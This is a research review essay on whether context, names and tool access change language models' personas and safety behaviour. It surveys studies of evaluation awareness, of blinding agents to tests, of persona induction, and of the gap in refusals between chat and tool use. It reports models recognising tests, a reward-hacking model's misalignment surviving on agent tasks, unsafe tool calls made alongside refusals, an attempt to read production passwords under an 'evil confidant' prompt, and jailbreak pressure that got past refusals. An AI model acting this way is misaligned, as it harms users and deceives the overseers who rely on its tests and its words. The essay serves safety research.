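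*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to look for influence that the model doesn't mention. The researchers restart a model from different points in its reasoning, sample many continuations, and see how the distribution of final answers changes. This can distinguish a hint that acts at one identifiable step from a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. The method would also work for names, but it needs access to the full reasoning. Some companies release only summaries or encrypted text, so a model that seems not to mention a name may have mentioned it in reasoning that researchers couldn't see.

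The paired experiment works whether or not the model mentions the folder's name. If behaviour differs reliably between two folders that are identical except for their names, the name had an effect. The traces can then help explain how.

### When a name reveals a test

The main confound in this kind of experiment is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Names and placeholder data can easily cause it. An agent that finds `vulnerable-app-001` next to `vulnerable-app-002` may suspect that it is in a benchmark and work more carefully, and a researcher could mistake the extra care for a change of persona.

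If the whole environment looks artificial, the model may suspect a test under every folder name. Comparing names is then still fair, but the results may not apply to real work. The problem is more serious when a name itself causes the suspicion, because this can create a difference between conditions or hide one. Researchers should therefore measure suspicion separately for each name. They shouldn't simply discard the runs in which the model mentions a test, because that would remove more runs from one condition than from the other and could bias the remaining sample.

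Souly and colleagues distinguish between models suspecting a test because of the task and suspecting one because of the environment. A request to help change a model's values may look like a test however realistic the files are. To isolate the effect of the environment, they re-created ordinary coding sessions from AISI's own use of Claude Code and asked models to tell the originals from the copies. They made the copies with a version of Petri, an auditing tool in which one model plays the user and invents the tool results for the model under test, and added a system prompt and tools modelled on Claude Code's. Separately, they counted how often models mentioned a possible test in scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. AISI later ran similar tests on Opus 5, and Anthropic published the results.

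| Model | Mentioned a test in the sabotage scenarios | Told real sessions from copies when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% without reasoning, 36.3% with | Near chance |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (preview) | 12.7% without reasoning, 17.1% with | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.8% | 95% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because before testing Opus 5, AISI made its environments more realistic and found questions that were better at eliciting recognition. With the same new questions, Opus 4.7 reached 72%. The table still shows that a model that rarely mentions tests can be very good at recognising them. Donnelly and colleagues cite another AISI comparison, in which recognition when the model was asked afterwards rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat spontaneous mentions as a lower bound on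 awareness, and recognition on request as probably closer to an upper bound.

Counting mentions of testing or simulation is error-prone. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched 1,680 runs for words such as "evaluator" and "simulation", and most of the matches were ordinary parts of the task. It is unknown how many real cases the search missed. *Value Leakage* (2026) instead used a scale that runs from no sign of awareness to confident recognition and counts remarks about a simulated environment. A scale like this suits folder names better, because they are more likely to raise a vague suspicion than a firm belief.

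*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) comes closest to measuring which parts of an environment give a test away. A judge model compared audits with real sessions, one pair at a time, and chose the more realistic of each pair. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it chose the audit, so 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. In audits where the agent had to fix code with an impossible test, the rate was 4.6% when the auditing model made up the whole environment and 32.8% when that model could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. With these resources, the judge was much less likely to call the audits "too clean", but it noticed inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because complicated projects are harder to simulate.

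Running the model inside its real harness also helps a little. In coding audits, Ahlqvist and colleagues raised the realism win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21% by placing it in Claude Code. For GPT-5.5 in its own harness, the rate rose from 0.1% to 3%. The gains for the other three models weren't statistically significant. The models mentioned testing unprompted no less often. Even when audits started from the first message of a real session, the best single method had a win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

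It is less clear how much this awareness changes what models do. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible test as the audits became more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that in more realistic audits, GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, while Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. But the more realistic audits also contained subtler requests and less pressure, so awareness may not explain the differences.

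Models also mistake real work for tests. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real Claude Code sessions as evaluations, and it was more suspicious of real conversations that involved harmful requests. So if a suspicious name changes a model's behaviour by making it think it is being tested, the same could happen in a real project.

### Blinding the agent

Contrast Security recommends blinding agents to the purpose of a run, much as medical trials blind patients to which treatment they receive. The company traced its `vulnfactory` problem to a folder name only by reading the coordinator's reasoning. It recommends giving working directories names that reveal nothing about the experiment, such as `work`, `repo` or `target`. It also recommends replacing revealing repository names with aliases, since a name like `cve-2023-12345-reproduction` reveals which flaw the agent should find. Finally,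 it recommends checking the output of every tool for paths, project names and environment variables (settings that programs can read), and redacting anything that reveals the run's purpose.

Software can do part of the audit. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with groups of tools that differ in reliability. The researchers scanned every user message for vocabulary tied to one group, and checked skill files and tool descriptions for wording that favoured one. They also searched the models' reasoning for signs that the models knew they were being tested. Explicit references to a test or experiment appeared in none of 35,095 reasoning items from one model and 37 of 44,240 from another. These low counts don't rule out awareness that the models didn't put into writing.

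In a test of names, the model has to see the name being tested, so researchers can blind only the other details. Neutral names are harder for people to work with, and blinding can't remove every clue. Contrast Security notes that an agent may still recognise a test from a suspiciously short program or a feature that nothing uses. Neutral names may also not be neutral for the model, as Radmard's nonsense questions suggest. A project in which every folder has a bland name may start to look "too clean".

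A reasonable compromise is to copy a real project and the first message of a real session, remove only the details that reveal the experiment, and then change the one name under test. The copy keeps the project's dead code, uneven naming and old commits, which are hard to invent convincingly. The result still applies mainly to projects of that kind, so the experiment should include several kinds.

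## How strong, broad and deep an induced persona is

If a model's surroundings have led it to take on a character, that character should also appear in answers that have nothing to do with those surroundings, and it should persist when challenged. The other two accounts don't require this, because a conclusion the model draws about its task lasts only as long as the task, and a habit appears only with its trigger. This is the first point on which the three accounts clearly differ, although role-play and fine-tuning can blur the difference.

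Researchers have measured the breadth and depth of personas induced by system prompts, biographies and lists of facts, all of which are more detailed than a folder name.

### Speaking as a character and acting like one

Berczi, Kim and colleagues built *Personascope* (2026) to measure whether a model that claims to be a character also behaves like one. They tested each combination of model, character and method on 30 items, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers against written rubrics. The main results are two scores between 0 and 1.

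Persona-adoption depth measures how far the model takes on the character's identity. It rises when the model calls itself the character, denies being an AI, doesn't admit to playing a part, and puts the character before the assistant. It also rises when the model stays in character under pressure, such as a request to drop any role and say who is really speaking.

Value drift measures conduct, and it rises when the model refuses fewer harmful requests, gives in over a long conversation, or gives misaligned answers to questions about values. To test for claims to impossible knowledge, the researchers also have the model write a short Python program in character, then ask whether there are limits to what it knows about Python. The score mostly counts movement towards harm, so a model that fully adopts the persona of Marie Curie still scores close to zero.

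The researchers used four methods to induce the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in GPT-4.1. They also tried a one-sentence system prompt, "You are Lord Voldemort."

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical questions and answers in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that ties the character to a tag, with the tag present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
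| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt that names the character and says to answer as him | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The name a model gives itself doesn't reliably predict how it will behave. With all four main methods, the model introduced itself as Voldemort, but its answers differed when the researchers asked how a leader can silence critical journalists. The version with facts in its context refused, as the ordinary assistant would. The tagged version recommended restrictive media laws, and the ordinary fine-tuned version suggested finding compromising material. The version with the full system prompt answered in Voldemort's voice and advised turning the public against the journalists.

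The same pattern appeared with Spiral, a persona the researchers hadn't designed. Spiral is a mystical character that a short seed text brings out in GPT-4o. It reached an adoption depth of 0.81, but it refused all 40 harmful requests and scored 96 and 94 out of 100 on two tests of alignment.

The version with facts in its context behaves much as the evidence account predicts. The model seems to infer that somebody wants role-play. It answers in character when the questions are about Voldemort, and drops the persona when a request is harmful or someone asks who is speaking. But in-context personas aren't always this shallow. Kim, Berczi and Ududec found that facts about harmful figures could bring out those figures' views on unrelated questions. They counted opinions, whereas value drift depends heavily on refusals, and a model may voice a villain's opinions while still refusing to help with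 a crime.

In *Personascope*, no combination produced much value drift unless the model also adopted the character's identity. This seems to count against the idea that a folder name could change a model's values while the model still calls itself the assistant. But the researchers only tried to induce named characters. Dubiński and colleagues' models, trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers even though their training data contained no particular character to identify with.

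### Resistant models and leading questions

Claude Haiku 4.5 was an outlier. Facts in the context barely changed its behaviour, and even a system prompt brought it to an adoption depth of only 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. It kept answering the identity questions as the assistant and rarely refused them. Berczi and colleagues think that Anthropic's character training is the likely cause, but they couldn't test this without a version of Haiku that lacked the training.

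The wording of the questions also had a large effect. Early versions of several items suggested the answer the researchers were looking for, and some striking results shrank or vanished once the researchers asked more openly. The score for Voldemort's claims to impossible knowledge fell from 0.94 to 0.55, and the rate at which tagged versions acknowledged playing a part fell from 0.95 to 0.45. The score on another item, which asked a tagged version to step out of character, fell from 0.80 to 0.00. The two main scores use the open wording. Tests of folder names carry the same risk, because a question like "Has working in this folder made you feel more like a hacker?" could create the persona it is supposed to detect.

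Most combinations had only eight samples per item, though the four main Voldemort versions had 32. One published example is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares two different requests. Voldemort refuses a request about dangerous chemistry on the third turn of a conversation and gives advice on suppressing the press by the ninth. The researchers present this as a gradual erosion of limits, but the model might have given the press advice on the third turn too.

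A reader of the *Personascope* post doubted that a short prompt can produce as deep a persona as fine-tuning, because other work had found large differences between the two under adversarial questioning. The ranking held with a second judge model, and the full prompt still scored between 0.91 and 0.99 when the researchers reworded it. But they ran these checks on only one character in one model, and a study that tested commitment in another way gives the reader's doubt some support.

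### What the network represents as true

Sturgeon and colleagues asked whether a model that speaks as Charles Darwin also comes to represent Darwin's beliefs as true. They trained a linear probe on the network's internal activity to separate 800 true statements from 800 false ones. They then compared two kinds of false statement. The first kind consists of things that the character's contemporaries believed, such as the theory that an invisible aether carries light. The second consists of falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Their measure was

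protection gap = change in score for the era's false beliefs − change in score for other falsehoods

The gap was positive for every method tested. On the probe's raw scale, it was 0.46 for 32 facts in the context and 0.86 for a system prompt. Scores for both kinds of statement fell, but scores for the era's beliefs fell less, so the positive gap doesn't mean that the network came to represent the aether as real.

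For methods that change the weights, the researchers rescaled the probe so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning Llama on 300 answers in a character's voice raised the score of false beliefs from the character's era by only 0.05. Emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow from training on narrow bad examples, raised the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. The comparison is rough because the two figures concern different statements. The probe may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than to anything like belief.

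The researchers backed up the probe with a behavioral test. They placed a false belief from the character's era in the model's previous answer and then wrote, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After persona fine-tuning, Llama stood by the false claim 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements that the character would have accepted. It often gave up the claim while staying in character. With a prompt or facts alone, it defended false beliefs even less often. Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains a model on a written constitution for the character and on self-descriptions in its voice, raised the rate for false beliefs to 62.3%.

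We should be careful about treating the probe result as evidence against the idea that context selects a character, because the probe measures the network rather than the persona. A novelist can write a convincing Darwin without believing in the aether. The persona's failure to defend the belief is stronger evidence, because a real Victorian naturalist would not drop the physics of the day at the first mild objection. On this evidence, context can supply a character's voice and opinions, but the model easily drops the character when challenged.

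### How many facts it takes

Sturgeon and colleagues also measured how often Llama 3.3 70B took on an identity as they added facts to the context. For each of 15 personas, they asked the model its name, birthplace, era, occupation and most important person, repeating each question five times, and averaged the results across personas. A separate score from 0 to 100 measured how much its answers to open-ended questions, such as its thoughts on the nature of truth, sounded like the character.

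| Facts in the context | Answers with the character's identity | Score on open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10.4% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 25.1% | 13.1 |
| 20 | 46.9% | 28.4 |
| 32 | 50.4% | 30.4 |
| A system prompt instead | 100.0% | 59.0 |

The average of 50.4% at 32 facts in Sturgeon and colleagues' study seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that identity curves crossed 50% between 3 and 10 facts. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of characters. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, more famous figures reached 80–100% while more obscure ones stayed at 0%, so the average describes hardly any individual persona. Five of the 15 characters were generic types, such as a 1930s radio engineer, whom a list of facts can't identify as a particular person. If all five had stayed at 0%, the ten named figures would have averaged about 76%.

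The choice of models also matters. Kim and her co-authors tested thirteen models, while these figures come from Llama alone, and *Personascope* shows how much models can differ. But the model can't be the whole explanation, because the same version of Llama identified as Hitler half the time after about six facts. The studies also used different questions and judges.

The top of the table may matter more for file names than the bottom. The 0.3% at four facts is one answer out of 375 (15 personas with 25 answers each). The score on open-ended questions didn't rise at four facts either, so there was no sign of a weak persona below the threshold. This fits the S-shaped curve in the earlier odds calculation, where the first few cues change almost nothing. These results also suggest that a project would need many hints at the same famous person before a model spoke as that person.

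### Biographies without instructions

A typical persona prompt both describes a character and tells the model to act as one, which makes facts and instructions hard to separate. Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, separated them by writing biographies that give the model no orders about how to write code. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each received one of three biographies or a neutral prompt, then solved 12 programming tasks. Five runs of each combination produced 480 completions. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance.

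Two of the biographies described engineers. The third, about a research librarian called Linnea, was meant only as a control of similar length, but it had the largest effect. In 55 of 60 answers, Opus wrote that it was a librarian and not a programmer, and 12 of the 60 contained no code. One answer began, "I think you've got the wrong Linnea, or at least the wrong desk." The average share of tests that Opus passed fell from 92% to 67%. GPT-5.5 received the same biography but wrote the code without such disclaimers, and its average fell only from 97% to 95%.

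The refusals account for most of the drop in the average. If Opus had passed its usual 92% of tests in the 48 answers that contained code, the 12 refusals alone would have lowered the average to about 74%. So when Opus wrote code as the librarian, the code was only slightly worse than usual.

This is the clearest case of a description changing what a model did, rather than how it sounded, without any instruction. It also shows that resistance to personas isn't a fixed trait of Anthropic's models, since Opus 4.8 acted on a biography while Haiku 4.5 hardly responded to an explicit prompt. Part of this difference may be due to the characters, because being a librarian doesn't conflict with a model's values the way being Voldemort does. The researchers noticed the refusals only afterwards, and they tested a single librarian.

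The evidence account can also explain the refusals. A company that fills a system prompt with a librarian's life story probably wants a library service, and an assistant could reasonably conclude that programming is outside its job. Opus spoke about its own desk and experience, which suggests it had taken on a character, but role-play in a library service would sound the same. Adding a sentence to the prompt welcoming programming requests would help separate the two explanations, because an assistant that had only misjudged its job should then write the code.

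The biographies of engineers had milder effects. A minimalist's biography made Opus's answers 30% shorter and GPT-5.5's 25% shorter, but it mentioned that his own code tends to be short, which comes close to an instruction. The biography of the other engineer, who was thorough, made Opus's answers 16% longer without improving them. No biography helped either model pass more tests, though both were already so near the maximum that an improvement would have been hard to see.

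### The same game in three stories

A task's setting can change an agent's behaviour more than a description of its personality does. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three text games with the same rules but different stories. The agent investigates a disease outbreak on an island, a fault in a company's computers, or a diamond theft in a mansion. Each game has four stages, and at each step the agent chooses whether to read a document, talk to somebody, run a test or move. Three models played the games with ten personality descriptions, such as "methodical" or "prefers conversation", in 1,890 sessions.

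The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the personality did. Agents talked most in the medical story, read most in the computer story and ran the most tests in the murder mystery. The personalities affected behaviour within each story, but these effects hardly carried over from one story to another. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personalities in one story identified them in another only 10.4% of the time, when guessing would give 10%.

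Personalities carried over better when their descriptions named something the agent could do. "Prefers learning through conversation" corresponds to choosing to talk, while "high-level thinking" doesn't correspond to any of the four actions available to the agent. One description had carried over well, but when the researchers removed its concrete words and kept its psychological content, its consistency across stories fell by 95%. This looks more like following an implicit instruction than having a character, because someone who is sociable by nature should stay sociable however they are described.

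Wang and colleagues argue that the story affects agents through associations in the pretraining text, such as the one between medicine and consultation, and not through sensible adaptation to the task. Their evidence is that agents in the medical and crime stories often did worse the more they favoured the typical action. But poor results don't rule out sensible adaptation, because an agent could reasonably expect interviews to help in an outbreak and be wrong about this particular game.

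The figure of 5 to 31 times also depends on the researchers' choices. They compared three very different stories with ten fairly mild learning styles, and a contrast between a saint and a criminal might have explained more. The numbers of documents and characters varied slightly between the games, which could account for some of the differences in reading and talking. Each story also changed both the setting and the agent's role, which was student, support engineer or detective. The experiment therefore shows that surroundings in a broad sense can have a strong influence, but each story fully describes a situation, and a folder called `mansion` would convey only a little of that.

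### Characters that a model has to infer

A coding session can last for hours, so it matters whether a persona persists. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models play the characters from there. Every prompt included a card describing the character's personality, relationships and private knowledge. The researchers interviewed the characters at five points in the story, and a judge model compared the answers with the cards.

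With the personality cards in place, average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the typical character's scores didn't decline. The researchers also had GPT-5.5 play all 40 stories without the cards. At first it could infer the characters from the world and earlier scenes, but its answers moved away from the cards as the transcript grew.

An inferred character is the closer parallel to a persona that an agent picks up from its files, so this suggests that such a persona would fade during long work. But the researchers ran these full stories without cards on only one model. The falling score also shows only that the character no longer matched the removed card, and the model may have developed a consistent character of its own as the plot moved on.

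Even characters described on a card had limited influence on decisions. At 3,846 points in the stories, a judge rated the character's action on a five-step scale from giving way to crossing a line, such as by force or deception. A judge that couldn't see the action decided which steps fit the card. The model also made each decision without the card, and at about three in four points that choice already fit the card. Depending on the model, the card demonstrably brought the action into line with the character at only 7–18% of the points where the character had passed the interviews.

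A high interview score didn't predict a larger effect on decisions. In one story, a character's card described her as putting her supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this in every interview and got full marks for her traits, but when her card called for forceful action, she chose the same more cautious course the model chose without the card. Zhang and colleagues note that their method may underestimate the cards' effect, because earlier scenes played with the cards stayed in the context. Still, the result is consistent with the claim in *Personascope* that a model can describe a character accurately and act much as it would have anyway.

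### File structure without meaning

These studies all changed what the context says. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, changed how it is arranged. Across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, he asked agents to begin every function that they wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. The instruction was in the project's CLAUDE.md file, and most of the sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6. McMillan varied four things:

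- the length of the file, from 25 to 500 lines
- the position of the instruction within it
- the number of configuration files, from one to four
- whether a second file contained an instruction that contradicted the first

None of the four had a detectable effect. Agents marked 60.0–67.7% of functions across the lengths tested and 61.8–67.7% across the positions. They marked 64.1% with a contradictory instruction and 63.7% without one. For length and contradiction, McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 and 19 to 1. He has no such support for position or the number of files, where the experiment can only rule out effects larger than about six percentage points.

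In the coding sessions, the odds that an agent added the comment were on average 5.6% lower for each further function, even though the instruction stayed in context. McMillan found this pattern only during the analysis, and it varied a great deal, with no overall decline in one task and a steep one in another. Still, an instruction can evidently lose some of its influence while it remains in context, so we can't assume that a stated persona would hold as well in a coding session as it did in the stories.

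*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) separates the effect of a file's content from the effect of its presence. OpenAI's Codex CLI passed 99.0% of hidden tests with no rules file, 100% with a neutral file of the same length as the rules file, and 67.7% with the rules. The drop came from the file's content, because the agent had followed a rule that conflicted with the tests. This result comes from one agent on 12 small projects, and the other three agents in the study changed by less than 2.5 points with the same rules.

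McMillan and Dhuri measured obedience and correctness, not persona, and neither varied file or directory names as a treatment. Their results make it less likely that a project's layout alone changes an agent's character, but they don't show whether a meaningful name does.

### Ranking the grades of context

The fairest comparison between the grades of context is GPT-4.1 as Voldemort, because the model, the character and the scoring stay the same. An instruction to answer in character produces a value drift of 0.64, a bare statement of who the model is produces 0.18, and 32 facts produce 0.09. Adoption depth falls in the same order. The ranking can change when the models differ. A description was enough to make Opus 4.8 turn down a fifth of its programming tasks, while Haiku 4.5 barely responded to an instruction.

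A bare name or path would presumably come last, but none of these studies measured one. The sentence "You are Lord Voldemort" is short, but it tells the model who it is, which a folder called `voldemort` does not. Earlier experiments with function prefixes and an author's name changed only names, but they examined the resulting code. Nobody asked the model who it was, asked it an unrelated question about values, or tested whether a new persona would survive a challenge.

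Since four facts changed Llama's identity in only one of 375 answers, a single folder name should almost never make a model call itself someone else. It could more plausibly make the assistant slightly hastier or more suspicious. The two *Personascope* scores would probably miss that change, because the model would still identify as the assistant and haste isn't among the harms counted as value drift.

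## Whether a model keeps its persona when it has tools

The three accounts also differ on whether a model has the same character everywhere or only in a particular setting. If surroundings select characters, a model could be one character in a chat window and another in a terminal, and its manner and values should change together. If surroundings are evidence about the task, the same assistant is at work in both places and should act differently only where the setting gives it a reason. If behaviour consists largely of trained habits, a response that developers taught in chat may not appear elsewhere.

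Most of the relevant experiments count refusals of harmful requests. Refusing is only one trait of the assistant persona, but it is easy to count, and it is part of the value-drift score in *Personascope*. These experiments also give the model much more context than a file name does. A tool list is long and detailed, and the rest of the prompt often changes with it.

### Adding a tool list

Researchers noticed in 2024 that models that refused harmful requests in chat didn't always refuse them when acting as agents. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes two early results. In one, a browser agent based on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people rewrote the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat. In the other, attackers got past models' safeguards more than 90% of the time by forcing the models to call functions. Those models are long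 out of date, and both results involved people working to defeat the refusals.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) split the move from chat to tool use into steps. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, while changing the system prompt, the visible tools and a closing instruction. The table shows the average refusal rate and the models whose rates fell most and least.

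| What the model receives with the request | Average of eight models | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to answer in words, and no tools | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| A system prompt that encourages tool use, but still no tools | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Visible tools, with an instruction to answer in words | 77% | 55% | 87% |
| Visible tools, with an instruction to call one | 53% | 10% | 78% |

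Telling the models to behave like agents had no consistent effect on how often they refused. All eight models refused less often when they were shown the tools, even though the prompt still asked for an answer in words.

The scoring method changed at the same step. A judge model identified refusals in the first two rows, while in the last two the researchers looked for calls to the harmful functions. This probably didn't cause the drop in refusals, because a model that helped in words without making a call wouldn't have counted as complying. But the refusal rates in the first two rows may be too high, since AgentHarm's requests ask for actions and a model without tools might decline simply because it can't carry them out.

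Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, followed individual requests from one setting to the other. They gave five open-weight models 384 harmful requests each, in chat and with tools for jobs such as trading shares or changing grades. Their main measure was

divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools / requests refused in chat

It ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Adding jailbreak-style pressure to the tool prompts made little difference for most of the models.

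This measure leaves out requests that a model accepted in chat but didn't act on when it had tools. Command R 7B failed to refuse 33% of the harmful requests in chat but made an unsafe call for only 11% when it had tools, largely because it rarely called a tool at all. In three of the five models, unsafe calls were less common than failures to refuse in chat. Only Qwen3-14B was clearly worse with tools, failing to refuse 25% of the requests in chat and making unsafe calls for 54% with tools. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that chat refusals are a poor guide to what a model does with tools, rather than that tools make every model more harmful. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that their tool prompts named specific tools, so the wording of the requests changed along with the tool list.

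The effect was smaller but consistent in a study of models that handle images as well as text. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared models with and without tools on three sets of harmful requests. With tools, failures to refuse rose for every model on every set, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6, they rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

### Refusing in text and controlling a robot

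The largest differences appear when models control robots. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five dangerous tasks. One instruction was to put a can on a burner, and the can held compressed air. Another was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll.

When a user named the objects and asked for step-by-step instructions in text, the models refused 73% of the time. When the models saw camera images and moved a simulated robot arm, they refused 19% of the time. The refusal rate was 18% when the prompt also listed the objects, so missing information doesn't explain the drop. On a physical robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials.

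Telling the models in text that they controlled a robot, and asking for their plan, raised refusals to 84%. Together with the second row of the table above, this counts against a simple version of the character account, in which the role of an agent selects a more reckless character. If that were true, we would expect describing the role to have some of the same effect. In both studies, refusals fell only when the models had something to act with.

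The robot transcripts suggest that the models often failed to think about the danger. In the 174 runs where a model complied with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cited these hazards in text. Controlling an arm from camera images is hard, and the models may have overlooked safety for that reason, without any change in their values. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour with the doll is harder to explain this way. It refused in every text sample, but when it had the same list of objects and control of the arm, it identified the doll as the target and tried to stab it in every trial. Its values might have changed with the setting, or it might have concluded that stabbing a doll hurts nobody. The results for single models are weak evidence because each task had only one wording and each model attempted each simulated task only five times per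 type of control.

### Saying no and doing it anyway

A model's words can also contradict its actions within a single run. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models mock tools for areas such as medicine and finance, and checked whether a model that refused in its closing message had already made a forbidden call. Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made such a call in 79% of the runs that ended in a refusal, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

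The scoring could explain this mismatch between words and actions without the model having one persona when it talks and another when it acts. The researchers judged the message after the last tool call, and in most areas they counted any call to a tool with sensitive data as forbidden. A model that opened the records, saw that they were confidential and then declined to pass them on would have been scored as refusing in its message but misbehaving in its tool use.

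Differences between models also depend on how readily they use tools. With a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21–33%. But Claude made no calls in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. A model can therefore appear to have a more cautious character because it tends to answer in words rather than call tools.

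One of Claude's reasoning traces shows how a setting could give an assistant a reason to act differently. The prompt asked Claude to play an "evil confidant" who ignores security rules. Claude recognised the trick and resolved not to play along, but then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls, which would stop the user if necessary. This fits the evidence account well, because Claude inferred from its surroundings that something else would check the request. The inference was poor, and it may also have been an excuse for a tool call that Claude would have made anyway.

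But the evidence account generally doesn't explain these results well. An action usually does more damage than a description of it, so a careful assistant should be more reluctant to act than to explain. Measurements of internal activity fit the idea of a trained habit better. When tools were present, Rodríguez and colleagues could still detect from the networks' activity whether a request was harmful, but the signal had to be much stronger before the model refused. So the models seem to recognise harm in both settings but refuse less readily outside chat. Gupta and colleagues found that a signal associated with refusal was weaker with tools in four of their five models. This weaker signal is only part of the explanation, because restoring it to its chat level prevented only 13–34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in the fifth, mostly by stopping the model from calling anything.

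### Safety training that covered only chat

Outsiders can't usually tell whether a model behaves worse with tools because its safety training neglected tool use. In a study published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic controlled the training themselves. Their models had learned reward hacking, which means cheating to collect the reward for a task, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The models had also become misaligned in other ways.

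The researchers then gave the models safety training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. The training prompts resembled ordinary chats. They next tested the models on chat-like questions and on agent tasks, some of which were realistic Claude Code sessions. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero on the chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained on the agent tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment.

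The 70% is a share of the original misbehavior, and it comes from the tests where most of that misbehavior survived the safety training. A model that misbehaved in 20% of runs on such a test before the training would still misbehave in about 14% afterwards.

The habit account explains this most simply. Training rewarded good behaviour on chat-like prompts, and the models learned it for prompts of that kind. Supporters of the character account can answer that the models ended up with a separate persona for each setting. *The persona selection model* describes a version of this idea called the router view, in which post-training builds a simple mechanism that picks a persona to suit the context. Such a mechanism might work badly in situations unlike those in training. Researchers could compare the two explanations by interrupting an agent task with one of the chat-like questions. The model's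 answer should be misaligned if it has a separate agent persona, and good if it has learned a habit tied to the form of the question.

The evidence account is weakest here, since an assistant with good values has no obvious reason to misbehave just because it has tools. The account could still explain the misbehavior if the models mistook the agent tasks for more training exercises in which cheating is rewarded.

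Two confounds remain. First, the chat tests mostly measured what the models said, while the agent tasks mostly measured what they did, so the task changed along with the setting. Second, the agent tasks probably resembled the work on which the models had learned to cheat. As in conditional misalignment, that resemblance could have brought back the bad behaviour even if the safety training had been broader. These models had also learned to cheat before the safety training began, so we can't infer from the 70% figure how ordinary assistants behave.

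### Taking tool results at face value

A tool's output can also affect a model. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) cites evidence that retrieved web pages can weaken a model's safety even when they are relevant and contain no planted instructions.

Models differ greatly in how much weight they give to a tool's output. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave six agents questions that their search tool couldn't answer. When the tool returned a refusal instead of irrelevant passages, the rate at which two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted they couldn't answer rose from 24% to 84%. An instruction in the prompt had raised it only to 32%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded more to the instruction, reaching 17% with it and only 3% with the tool's refusal. Admitting ignorance is only distantly related to persona, but the experiment shows that a tool result can outweigh the prompt in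 one model and hardly matter in another from the same company.

### Grok 4 looks itself up

The best-known case of a model taking its identity from a tool is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. A day earlier, the Grok account on X had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had just told that chatbot not to avoid politically incorrect claims. In an apology quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed a change to the code that feeds the bot and said that the language model was not the cause.

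Grok 4 then came across the episode through a web search. According to xAI's explanation of July 15, reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet when users asked for one. The results included a viral meme about "MechaHitler", a name that an earlier chatbot had used under different instructions, and Grok 4 took its answer from the meme.

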